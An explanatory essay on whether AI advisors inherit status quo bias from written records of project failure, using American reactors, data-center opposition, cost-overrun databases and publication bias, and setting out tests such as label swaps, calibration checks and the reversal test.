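# Status Quo Bias in AI Advice and Historical Records of Project Failure

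## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current one, beyond what its expected results justify. Economists and psychologists have measured it in people since the 1980s. Researchers now also ask whether it affects language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large bodies of text. That text includes a failure record, meaning written accounts of projects that ran late or over budget, met public opposition or were cancelled. An AI advisor is a language model that someone asks to recommend one of several options. It may have learned from the failure record to judge new projects more pessimistically than the facts support. Its advice would then lean too far toward the incumbent option, which is the technology, treatment or plan already in use.

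### A utility asks for advice

Suppose an electric utility owns a gas plant near the end of its planned life, and its planners ask an AI advisor whether to extend the plant by twenty years or build a nuclear reactor. If the advisor was trained on American news and government reports, its training data will include many accounts of the country's recent reactor projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) summarizes that history. By late 2008, companies had announced up to 30 new reactors. Then natural gas prices fell, rules on carbon dioxide stayed uncertain, and most of the projects went on hold. Construction began on four reactors. Two, in Georgia, entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 after large cost overruns and long delays. Two identical reactors in South Carolina were canceled in July 2017. In Idaho, the developers of a smaller, newer design gave up on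 their project in November 2023 because local power systems had not committed to buying enough of its electricity.

That history could reach the utility's planners as bad advice through a chain of four links:

1. The record: written accounts misstate how often such projects fail, perhaps because a cancellation fills more pages than a plant that opens quietly.
2. The learned belief: training leaves the model with an estimate that carries the same error.
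3. The forecast: for this particular reactor, the model gives too low a probability of completion on time and on budget.
4. The recommendation: the advisor favors extending the gas plant, where an accurate forecast would have favored the reactor.

Evidence for one link does not establish the others. A count of newspaper stories might show that the press dwells on cancelled reactors, but the model could still have learned the right completion rate from engineering databases. A forecast might be far too low without changing the advice, because the reactor would be rejected on cost anyway. The Congressional Research Service cites federal estimates of 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for a new nuclear plant entering service in 2031, tax credits included, against 7.7 cents for an advanced gas plant. An advisor might also forecast accurately and still favor the existing plant. No single study appears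 to have followed one model through all four links, so the evidence has to be drawn from several studies.

Human regulators face similar choices. The North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Issues Order on Carbon Plan and Integrated Resource Plan* (2026) describes a decision of 16 November 2026 that postpones the retirement of certain coal units and has the utility, Duke, pursue about 2,730 megawatts of new combined-cycle gas generation. The order also keeps a reactor possible by allowing up to $440 million of spending on nuclear development through 2028. It schedules a technical conference in 2027 before any decision to build one. If an AI advisor proposed the same plan, a reader could not tell from the recommendation alone whether the advisor was biased toward familiar kinds of power plant or might be right.

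### Measuring a preference for the current option

Experimenters get around that difficulty by holding the options fixed and changing only their position. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, at Boston University and Harvard. One question concerned an inheritance. In the neutral version, a great-uncle has left the student a large sum of money, and the student picks one of four investments:

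- a moderate-risk company, with a 50% chance of gaining 30%, a 20% chance of no change and a 30% chance of losing 20%;
- a high-risk company, with a 40% chance of doubling, a 30% chance of no change and a 30% chance of losing 40%;
- treasury bills, with a nearly certain return of 9%;
- municipal bonds, with a tax-free return of 6%.

In the status quo version, the student inherits a portfolio from the great-uncle, with a significant part already in one of the four investments, and decides whether to leave it there. The taxes and commissions on any change are described as insignificant, so they are not a good reason to keep the existing investment. There were four such versions, each with a different investment already in the portfolio.

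A cautious investor and a bold one can reasonably disagree about these four options, so no single answer is a mistake. What a consistent investor should not do is change the answer because the money arrived in a different form. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students did change it:

| Investment | Chosen when neutral | Chosen when already held | Chosen when another was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 32% | 39% | 29% |
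| High-risk company | 18% | 28% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 18% | 29% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 32% | 47% | 21% |

Every option was most popular when it was the inherited one. The groups were small, though (19 students saw the version with inherited municipal bonds), and of the four differences between the last two columns, only the one for municipal bonds is statistically convincing. Pooling six such questions gives stronger evidence. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if a share *n* of people choose an option under neutral wording, about 0.177 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* when something else is. If two options are equally popular under neutral wording, making one the status quo splits the choices 59 to 41 in its favor. With four equally popular options, the status quo gets 38.5% instead of 25%. The bias was weaker when people had stronger preferences,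 which suggests looking for it first in close decisions.

The result has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans each and found the bias in three, including the investment question. The fourth, about the color of a car, gave no substantial support. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had a chatbot put three of the questions to 756 people. After a simple preliminary task, the results matched earlier work in two of the three. The chatbot only asked the questions, and people made the choices. Still, users who share an advisor's bias toward the existing option would do little to resist it.

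The same design works for an AI advisor almost unchanged. A label swap changes only which option the question calls the current one. If the advisor recommends gas when the utility runs a gas plant and nuclear when it runs a reactor, with the same costs and risks in both versions, then the label caused the change. This holds whichever plant is better. But a label swap tests only the fourth link, so it cannot show that the failure record had anything to do with the result.

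### Inaction and famous names

Two other tendencies can produce the same advice as status quo bias, and experiments often mix them up with it.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) held intentions and consequences constant and found that people often rated harmful acts as more immoral, or as worse decisions, than harmful omissions. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 people, reproduced one of the 1991 experiments.

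Keeping the current option usually means doing nothing, so status quo bias and omission bias tend to lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices when keeping the current option requires action. If the gas plant's permit lapses unless the utility's board votes to renew it, a board with omission bias lets the plant close, while a board with status quo bias votes to keep it.

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, made this separation in an experiment with 50 people. Some questions described a change that would go ahead unless the person objected, so inaction would change the current state. When a person's choices flipped as the action and inaction labels moved between options, 72% of the flips favored inaction. When choices flipped as the status quo label moved, 51% favored the status quo, close to the 50% expected by chance. Ritov and Baron concluded that at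 least part of what others had called status quo bias is omission bias. Omission bias did not explain all of their results, because 62% of the flips favored the status quo when both options required an action.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes what omission bias would look like in a language model. The model would advise letting a surgery proceed if it were already scheduled, but would advise the same patient against scheduling one if it were not. The medical facts are the same in both cases, and the model would recommend whichever option requires no intervention. Whether this is also status quo bias depends on whether the status quo means the patient's present condition or the existing plan. The plan matters more for an AI advisor, because an incumbent option can be a plan. *CogBias* (2026), another study of biases in language models, defines omission bias and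 status quo bias separately but groups them under one heading, which makes it harder to tell what a given score measures.

A preference for well-known names is also different from status quo bias. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. One brand was real and nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. "Incumbent" here means the market leader, and nothing in the setup indicated that the shopper already used it. A model with this preference could advise someone happy with an obscure cream to switch to the famous one, which is the reverse of status quo bias.

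The preference for famous names was also weak. Chu and Hou estimate that an unknown brand needed a rating advantage of about 0.075 stars to be chosen half the time. When the unknown brand had clearly better specifications, the famous one was chosen less than 5% of the time. Fame worked as a tiebreaker, and real choices between a gas plant and a reactor are seldom ties, so a perfect score on identical products is weak evidence about those choices.

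### Base rates and how to score a forecast

Judging whether an advisor is too pessimistic requires something to compare its forecasts with. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of cases, called the reference class. The choice of reference class can matter more than any later refinement.

American reactors show how much the completion rate depends on which projects are counted. Companies had announced up to 30 reactors by late 2008, and two were completed, or about 7%. Construction began on only four of them, and half of those were finished. Including Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, an older reactor finished after a two-decade halt, raises the rate to three in five. A proposal on paper is best compared with the announced reactors, and a project under construction with the four or five that were started. Even then, the numbers are tiny,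 and the Georgia and South Carolina reactors shared a design, so their outcomes are hardly independent. Cheap gas also stopped many of the announced projects, so a utility that expects gas to become expensive has reason to give those cancellations less weight.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an advisor gives a 20% chance of success to each of a hundred projects, about twenty should succeed. The Brier score condenses a set of forecasts into one number, the mean squared difference between each forecast probability *p* and its outcome *o*, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

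Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose five of ten projects finish on time. An advisor that gave every project a 20% chance of finishing on time is off by 0.8 on the five successes and by 0.2 on the five failures. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.34. An advisor that gave every project a 50% chance scores 0.25 and is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose between projects. An advisor that gave the successes a 90% chance and the failures a 10% chance scores 0.01.

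An optimist that gave every project an 80% chance of success would also score 0.34, the same as the pessimist. A Brier score measures the size of forecasting errors but not their direction, so a poor score cannot by itself show that a forecaster is too pessimistic. That requires comparing the average forecast with the base rate, which is 50% here. The pessimist's average forecast is 20%, and the optimist's is 80%.

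### How the record gets into a model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and most of its information about subjects such as reactors or surgery comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model answers, for example through sample answers and ratings of its responses. Fine-tuning could make the model's answers more cautious, whatever the pretraining documents contained.

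Training data also end at a date called the training cutoff, so a model's record of a failed project can be out of date. For example, the owner of the cancelled South Carolina reactors has since invited outside proposals to acquire and complete them, according to the Congressional Research Service. A model whose cutoff falls before that invitation has data on the cancellation but not on the invitation. Thirteen American reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, and owners now plan to restart three of them. An advisor with web search can find such news if it looks, but it must also give the news enough weight against years of older text.

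### The rival hypothesis

The record may lean toward success, the opposite of what has been suspected so far. Companies, researchers and sponsors all have reasons to publicize what worked, so published writing may overreport success, and a model trained on it would be too optimistic about new options. Reactors fit this explanation about as well as the first one. Each of the projects announced by 2008 had hopeful coverage before it had an outcome, and new promises keep arriving. Executive orders of May 2025, for example, set a goal of 400 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present level.

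One of Chu and Hou's experiments gives the rival hypothesis some support. They kept the products identical and added claims of clinical evidence to an unknown brand's description, some of them invented, such as a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. The unknown brand then won 73% of the time, up from about 4%. Sales pressure such as "limited stock" raised the figure only to about 12%. Writing that resembles evidence of success can evidently pull a model away from the familiar choice, at least for skin cream and when the writing is in the question itself. The experiment doesn't show whether text absorbed in training has the same effect.

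The two hypotheses predict forecasting errors in opposite directions, so comparing forecasts with outcomes can in principle decide between them. This comparison doesn't establish what the advisor will recommend, because a model might overestimate how well new reactors will turn out and still recommend that the utility keep its gas plant. Bias that comes from wrong forecasts (the belief component) therefore needs to be treated separately from any bias that remains when the recommendation is compared with the model's own forecasts (the choice component).

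## How written records misstate how often projects fail

Two things determine how common failure looks to someone who only reads about projects: how often they fail, and how much people write about a failure compared with a success. Call the true failure rate *f*, the average amount written about each failure *a*, and the average amount written about each success *b*. Then:

Share of the record about failures = *f·a* / (*f·a* + (1 − *f*)·*b*)

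Suppose 20 of 100 projects fail, and journalists, auditors and campaigners write five pages about each failure and one about each success. Failures then take up 100 of the record's 180 pages, or 56%. If they instead write one page about each failure and five about each success, failures take up 20 of 420 pages, or 5%, even though the failure rate is still 20%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the recorded odds of failure are the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. If the ratio is 5, true odds of 1 to 4 become recorded odds of 5 to 4. Dividing the recorded odds by the ratio gives the true odds, and from them the true failure rate. If the ratio is the same for every technology, the record still ranks them correctly by failure rate. The ranking can be wrong only if the ratio differs between technologies, for instance because a cancelled reactor makes national news and an abandoned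 solar farm does not.

The fivefold ratio is a made-up number to illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody appears to have counted the pages written per failed and per finished energy project, so the size of the distortion, and even its direction, has to be inferred from less direct evidence. That evidence bears only on the written record, the first link in the chain.

### Cost overruns in project accounts

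One way around the problem is to ignore the stories and open the accounts. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected budgets and final costs for more than twenty years. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare 11,011 projects of 23 types. Their data come from project owners, auditors, official reports and academic research, and they rejected newspaper articles as unreliable. They measure cost overrun by comparing the final cost with the estimate at the time of the final investment decision, after removing inflation. Seven of the 23 types give an idea of the range:

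| Project type | Number of projects | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Reactors do have a bad record on cost, so an AI advisor that expects a new reactor to cost far more than its sponsors promise is not showing bias. The figures for solar rest on weaker evidence, since 2% of 41 projects is a single project.

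Averages can mislead even when nobody has selected the cases. Only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, about 51%, cost more than their estimates. IT projects make up almost half of the sample and overran by 73% on average, but fewer than one in five of them overran by more than 50%. A minority of projects with very large overruns accounts for much of that average. A model trained on text that often repeats the 73% figure could easily predict that overrun for a typical IT project, which finishes much closer to its budget.

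These data have their own selection bias, toward successful projects. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) gives four reasons why badly run projects are probably underrepresented. Organizations that keep good records tend to be better managed. Having the records may itself help managers control costs. Managers with large overruns have a motive to withhold their figures, and managers who do share can pick whichever estimates flatter them. The data also leave out projects abandoned halfway, such as the two South Carolina reactors, because they have no final cost to compare with the estimate.

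Sponsors' own estimates are skewed even further toward success. In the transport data that Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend in the 2018 paper, 86% of projects cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. Business cases and press releases repeat those low estimates, which fits the rival hypothesis that the record overstates success.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy for low estimates is reference class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They argued that planners go wrong by concentrating on the details of their own project and neglecting how similar ones turned out. Flyvbjerg sets out the procedure in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013):

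1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out the distribution of results in that class, for example what share of projects overran by 20% or less, by 40% or less, and so on.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely result.

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) for Britain's Department for Transport, using a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's. Of the 355 rail projects in it, half overran by 19% or less, and 80% overran by 60% or less. Planners can use these figures to set a budget without having to imagine what might go wrong. If their basic estimate for a new railway is £1 billion, they would budget £1.19 billion for an even chance of not overspending, or £1.6 billion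 for an 80% chance.

The calculation assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than past ones. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that planners who adjust the result because they think their project is special can reintroduce the original bias, so they should adjust only on strong evidence. The same warning applies to pessimists who think a project is especially likely to fail. A reference class includes the dull successes that few people write about, so in principle it can correct a selective record whether that record overstates or understates failure.

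Britain made reference class forecasting mandatory for large government projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examines whether it helped by comparing 39 large British transport projects that used the method with 68 American ones that did not, all approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. The British projects overran by 5% on average, against 38% in an earlier review of 50 British projects. British planners had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American planners had aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

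The result is encouraging, but weaker than a fall from 38% to 5% suggests. Park looked only at transport, while the earlier review covered large public procurement in general. Park also left out cancelled projects, which would have included many of the worst. And the method works by raising budgets, which shrinks the overrun even if the railway costs the same to build. That is acceptable for forecasting, which aims to set a budget close to the final cost, but the figures don't show that anything got cheaper.

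Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally favorable results for the method, with some serious exceptions. One is a Danish program to replace the country's railway signals, which Themsen (2019) describes in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*. The network's managers used the method to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner. They later announced that they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion, finish at least nine years late and scale back their ambitions. One bad outcome does not refute the method, since a budget with an 80% chance of holding should fail one time in five. Themsen also makes a stronger, broader argument that people with interests of their own put every estimate together, and that using a statistical procedure does not take them out of the process.

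Critics also dispute why projects overrun. The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes of scope and complexity more than optimism or deceit. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, reported Love's charge that Flyvbjerg had "fooled many people". Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that honest mistakes should produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, and that the data show no such balance. This is a good argument against purely random error, but it does less to distinguish optimism from a general difficulty in foreseeing complications, which would also push costs upward. The cause matters less to a forecaster than whether the pattern will continue.

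The size of a cost overrun depends on which budget the final cost is compared with. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui favor comparing it with the budget when contracts are signed, while Flyvbjerg uses the budget when the decision to build is made. The later baseline usually gives a smaller overrun. Two accurate accounts of the same railway can therefore give different overruns, and an AI model that draws on both may not keep track of which baseline each one used.

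The most practical difficulty is choosing the reference class. The British update treats 20 to 30 similar projects as enough, but some technologies don't have that many. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) pooled nuclear data after finding that power and storage projects had similar cost profiles for overruns of up to 300%. A utility considering a reactor has the same problem, because it must choose between four or five recent American cases and 196 worldwide that include other designs, regulators and decades. Sponsors can choose a class that flatters their project. They can also start from a low estimate, knowing that someone will raise it later.

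### Opposition to data centers

Cost data are of little use for judging whether a project gets built at all, a question where public opposition matters more. American data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, are a useful case because the opposition is recent and well documented. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) inventories 2,191 projects and matches them to 603 local restrictions in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 534 of those restrictions in 2026. On November 3 of that year, voters in 39 places decided 42 ballot questions about data centers and chose rejection or restriction every time.

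Most data center projects in the inventory have not been cancelled, though someone who had read only about those votes might conclude that communities usually stop them. The inventory has a county and an announcement month for 898 projects. By October 2026, developers had started building 388 of them and cancelled 95, and the other 415 were still at the announcement stage. The cancelled projects were 11% of the total, or 20% of those that had either started construction or been cancelled. The worked example above also uses a 20% failure rate, so if writers gave each cancellation five times as much space as each construction start, most of the record would be about cancellations.

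A restriction also does not always stop a project. In 256 of the 445 counties, Miklian found no recorded project that the restriction could have stopped. Other restrictions exempted the projects that had prompted the argument. When Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centers in March 2026, it let two projects already seeking permits continue under the old rules.

Recorded protest was a poor guide to whether a project would go ahead. Miklian looked at 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement. For 71 of them, the sources recorded some opposition in the county before the restriction, and 17 of those projects (24%) had started construction. For the other 39, the sources recorded no earlier opposition, and only one project (3%) had started. Miklian had expected the reverse. One possible explanation is that a permit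 application gives residents something concrete to organize against but also protects the project from a later ban on new applications. If so, some of the most heavily documented protests were against projects that went ahead.

Across all 110 cases, 16% of projects had started, compared with 47% of the rest. Most of that gap reflects timing, because developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026 and had little time to build. After adjusting for announcement month and size, Miklian estimates a difference of about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

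Local journalism affects what enters the record. In counties with at least three listed news outlets, reporters had covered 60% of projects by the month they first appeared in the inventory, compared with 40% in counties with fewer outlets. A data center in a place with little local press may therefore leave hardly any early coverage, whatever its outcome. The opposition records also have weaknesses. When language models checked 100 entries from one tracker of opposition groups against excerpts from the sources, they found full support for the named group in seven and partial support in ten.

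### Missing negative results

In science and medicine the selection runs the other way, and researchers have measured it much better. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, and scientists often put the others in a drawer. This is publication bias. Sungmin Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, collects several measurements of it:

- In more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, the share reporting positive results rose above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.
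- Researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments with US National Science Foundation funding.
- Of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow, 93% claimed to beat conventional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison.

The clearest measurement comes from psychology. A journal agrees to publish a registered report before anyone knows the study's result, so a disappointing finding cannot prevent publication. Positive results appeared in 96% of 152 standard papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports.

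Those two percentages are enough to run the selection formula backwards. Suppose the registered reports show the true rate, so that 56% of studies fail to find the predicted effect. If such studies make up only 4% of the standard literature, a negative result must be about one-thirtieth as likely to appear there as a positive one. The real imbalance may be smaller, because researchers might choose the registered format for riskier ideas. Some of it also comes from researchers who rework a negative study until it looks positive, so that a failure is recorded as a success. Still, the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of about 30 before the record overstated how often studies fail.

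Medicine has a similar gap between the literature and the results, though the available figures are harder to compare. Over 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved, according to a study Lee cites. Readers would hardly guess this from journals in which more than four in five papers report success. But the two figures measure different things, since a drug can do well in several published trials and then fail the last one, and all of those papers could be accurate. Lee argues that language models inherit the literature's optimism and proposes experiments to test this, but has not run them.

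### What a cancellation leaves out

All these counts treat a cancelled project as a failure, and for some purposes it is one, since investors can lose money and a town can be left without a power plant. But cancellation doesn't show that the project would have performed badly. Cheap natural gas ended many of the American reactor plans of 2008 before anyone could learn how those reactors would run. A cancer trial may close because too few patients enrolled, so the closure is almost no evidence about the drug.

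Even the reason for a cancellation is easy to get wrong. Of the 110 data center projects that faced an early restriction, developers had cancelled 24. In eight cases the restriction came first, in six both happened in the same month, and in ten the cancellation came first. Readers who see a cancelled data center and a county ban mentioned in the same paragraph of a news story may assume the ban caused the cancellation, but in those ten cases the restriction came too late to be the cause. Miklian notes that trouble with financing or grid connections can hurt a project before a council acts.

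It would be just as wrong to assume that cancelled projects would have done as well as finished ones, because owners have good reasons to abandon the projects with the worst prospects. Leaving cancellations out therefore makes projects look more successful overall. The safest treatment is to report them separately and say how much the results depend on them. For the data centers, the cancellation rate will end at 11% if all 415 undecided projects go ahead and at 57% if developers drop them all.

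Even a complete count of cancelled projects would leave out the benefits those projects would have produced. When a utility abandons a reactor, auditors can add up the money it spent, but nobody measures the electricity the reactor would have generated or identifies the people who would have breathed cleaner air. Similarly, when a company gives up on a drug too early, there is no list of the patients the drug would have cured. Such losses mostly appear as estimates, if anyone makes them, whereas the losses from trying something new are recorded with names, dates and invoices. The record also omits the accidents and later overruns that an abandoned project would have had, which can make the project look better than it was. Which omission is larger depends on how good the project would have been.

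Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan of how reference class forecasting would have affected the planning of 57 hydroelectric dams that the World Bank helped finance. The higher cost estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs, and overall the method would not have improved the economic performance of the group. The researchers could calculate the lost benefits only because the dams had been built. If planners had followed the more cautious forecasts, there would be no record of how the rejected dams performed, and the caution would have looked wiser than it was.

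### Which way each field's record leans

In medicine and experimental science, the published record almost certainly makes success look too common. The imbalance is large and appears in several disciplines, and the comparison with registered reports measures it almost directly. A model that based its expectations on journals would be too hopeful about new treatments, which is the opposite of status quo bias. However, the benefits patients missed because a trial was cancelled or a cure went unused are largely unrecorded.

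Records of energy and infrastructure projects are not all biased in the same direction. Sponsors' plans understate the cost of new projects, and databases of finished projects probably make such projects look somewhat better than they are. News coverage may make them look worse by dwelling on disasters, but this is a guess without a count of coverage per project. For reactors, it matters less than it seems, at least on cost, because financial accounts show large overruns independently of news coverage.

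Written records are most likely to overstate failure when they cover contested local construction. Votes and restrictions against data centers are numerous and newsworthy, yet about four times as many projects have started construction (388) as have been cancelled (95). But Miklian did not measure how much people wrote about each group, and almost half of the projects have no outcome yet.

These differences between fields can be used to test whether the written record causes a model's errors. If it does, the same model should overestimate how often drugs and experiments succeed and perhaps underestimate how often data centers do. A model that underestimates success in all of these fields probably does so for another reason, such as fine-tuning.

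## When a history of failure justifies the familiar option

Some new projects are worse bets than what they would replace, so an advisor that favors the familiar option may be right. Whether it is right depends on the new project's true chance of success and on what success and failure are worth.

Suppose a new project is worth 100 if it succeeds and −40 if its developer cancels it, while the incumbent is certain to be worth 30. The units could be millions of dollars. If the chance of success is *p*, the new project's expected value (its average result over many such projects) is:

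100*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 140*p* − 40

The new project beats the incumbent only if *p* is above 50%.

### Three advisors with the same recommendation

Suppose three advisors all recommend the incumbent:

| Advisor | True chance of success | Advisor's forecast | True expected value of new project | Verdict on keeping the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | 16 | Correct |
| Second | 80% | 44% | 72 | Belief error |
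| Third | 80% | 80% | 72 | Choice error |

The first advisor is right, because the new project is worth 14 less than the incumbent on average. The second has learned from a record with the fivefold skew toward failures described earlier, which makes a true success rate of 80% look like 44%. At 44%, the project seems to be worth only 21.6, so rejecting it is logical. But that mistake loses 42 on average. The third advisor forecasts correctly but still recommends rejecting the project, with the same average loss.

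A skewed record leads to the wrong decision only in some cases. With these payoffs and a fivefold imbalance, the second advisor wrongly rejects projects whose true chance of success is between 50% and about 83%. Below 50%, rejection is correct anyway, and above 83%, even the distorted forecast is high enough to favor the new project.

### The belief and choice components

Over many decisions, a tester can split an advisor's tilt toward the incumbent into two parts. This takes three percentages: how often the advisor recommends the incumbent (*R*), how often the incumbent is better according to the advisor's own forecasts (*F*), and how often it is better according to the true chances (*T*). Then:

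- Belief component = *F* − *T*
- Choice component = *R* − *F*

Suppose the incumbent is truly better in 40% of decisions, the advisor's forecasts favor it in 55%, and the advisor recommends it in 70%. Forecast error and the gap between forecasts and recommendations then each add 15 percentage points of tilt toward the incumbent. The two components can also cancel out. If the forecasts were too optimistic about the alternatives and favored the incumbent in only 25% of decisions, but the advisor still recommended it in 40%, the total tilt would be zero despite two 15-point errors.

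Better calibration can remove the belief component. If an advisor gives projects a 44% chance of success and 80% of them succeed, its users can learn to read 44% as 80%, which corrects the second advisor's mistake. The third advisor's forecast is already accurate, so calibration doesn't fix its mistake.

Researchers have measured how often models act against their own forecasts. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models on 200 cases, such as whether a student would drop out. They first asked for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence along with the costs of the two possible mistakes, and asked for a probability and a decision. A model that minimizes expected cost should act when its probability is at least:

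cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly holding back)

In the example above, choosing a project that fails yields −40 instead of 30, and passing up one that succeeds yields 30 instead of 100. Each mistake means a loss of 70, so the threshold is 70/140, or 50%, as before.

When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Reasoning step by step cut that to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models. The score counts contradictions in both directions, so it isn't evidence that the models prefer the status quo. Their probabilities also shifted once costs were mentioned, even though the evidence was the same. Testers should ask for a forecast both before and after describing the payoffs. With only the later forecast, an advisor that lowered its forecast to fit its choice would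 seem only to have misjudged the probability.

Stronger models seem more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, posed equivalent decisions in three ways: as a probability threshold, as penalties for mistakes and as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested, acted at close to the thresholds it was given. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. For the best models, the answer to a single question about probability also captured over 90% of what could be predicted from all their other answers, so asking for a forecast is a reasonable way to learn what such a model expects.

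Reasoning can affect forecasts as well as choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that reasoning made agents' actions more consistent with their inferred beliefs on all three sets of tasks, while the beliefs became less certain.

A choice component is not always a mistake. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that its account of belief-based choice also covers cautious agents that plan for the worst of several plausible cases. If the third advisor's best estimate is 80% but it considers anything from 45% to 95% plausible, the worst case is worth only 23, so the advisor chooses the incumbent. That much caution is debatable, but the advisor can state it as a policy and apply it to every option, including the incumbent.

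### When an accurate average misleads

An advisor can be calibrated on average and still recommend the wrong option, for example because the reference class is too broad. The first advisor's 40% might combine two equally common kinds of project, one with a 70% chance of success and the other with 10%. Always keeping the incumbent is worth 30 per decision. Choosing the new project only when it is of the better kind raises the average value to 44. An advisor who forecast 40% for every project would be calibrated but would miss that gain.

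Large dams are one such class. *Improving hydropower choices via an online and open access tool* analyzes Brazilian projects and concludes that large dams can be either good or bad. However, narrowing the class can make the results less reliable. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in which matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but reduced reliability because fewer comparable projects remained. Relying on a project's own figures instead is also risky. Brazil's Belo Monte dam cost about 52% more than anticipated, which changed the hydropower study's conclusion about whether it was worth building.

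Conditions can also change after the record was written. The investment bank Lazard (2026), in its annual *Levelized Cost of Energy+*, puts the cost of electricity from new gas plants at a 15-year high, with turbines in short supply. An American reactor proposed now may therefore be more likely to be completed than those planned before gas became cheap, unless other obstacles have grown since.

Finally, an advisor may scrutinize the incumbent less than the new project. The example treats the incumbent's value of 30 as certain, but an old gas plant can break down or its fuel can become more expensive. If there is a 25% chance that the plant will be worth −10 instead of 30, its expected value falls to 20, and the new project needs only a 43% chance of success. Even the second advisor's distorted forecast of 44% would then favor the new project.

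The harm the familiar option does to other people is also easy to leave out. When the hydropower study included greenhouse gas emissions, the calculated value of all but one of the Brazilian projects rose, because the existing power supply would have emitted more than the dams.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias without knowing the right answer. If someone thinks that both increasing and decreasing some quantity would make things worse, they should explain why its present level is the best one nearby. Most levels of most quantities are not the best nearby, so failure to give a good reason is grounds for suspecting bias.

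Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Many people who expect bad consequences from it would also oppose lowering intelligence, and Bostrom and Ord argue that these people have no good explanation for why the current level should be best.

The test allows for good reasons to keep the status quo. Switching the United States to metric units might cost more than it is worth, even if the metric system is better. Risk can also justify staying with the familiar option, but only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since results can turn out better than expected as well as worse.

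Suppose a utility gets 30% of its electricity from reactors and the rest from gas, and its AI advisor opposes building another reactor, which would raise the nuclear share to 40%. To apply the reversal test, we ask the advisor whether the utility should instead close a reactor and let the share fall to 20%. If the advisor opposes that too, the failure record cannot explain both answers, because a history of cancelled construction is no reason to keep a finished reactor open.

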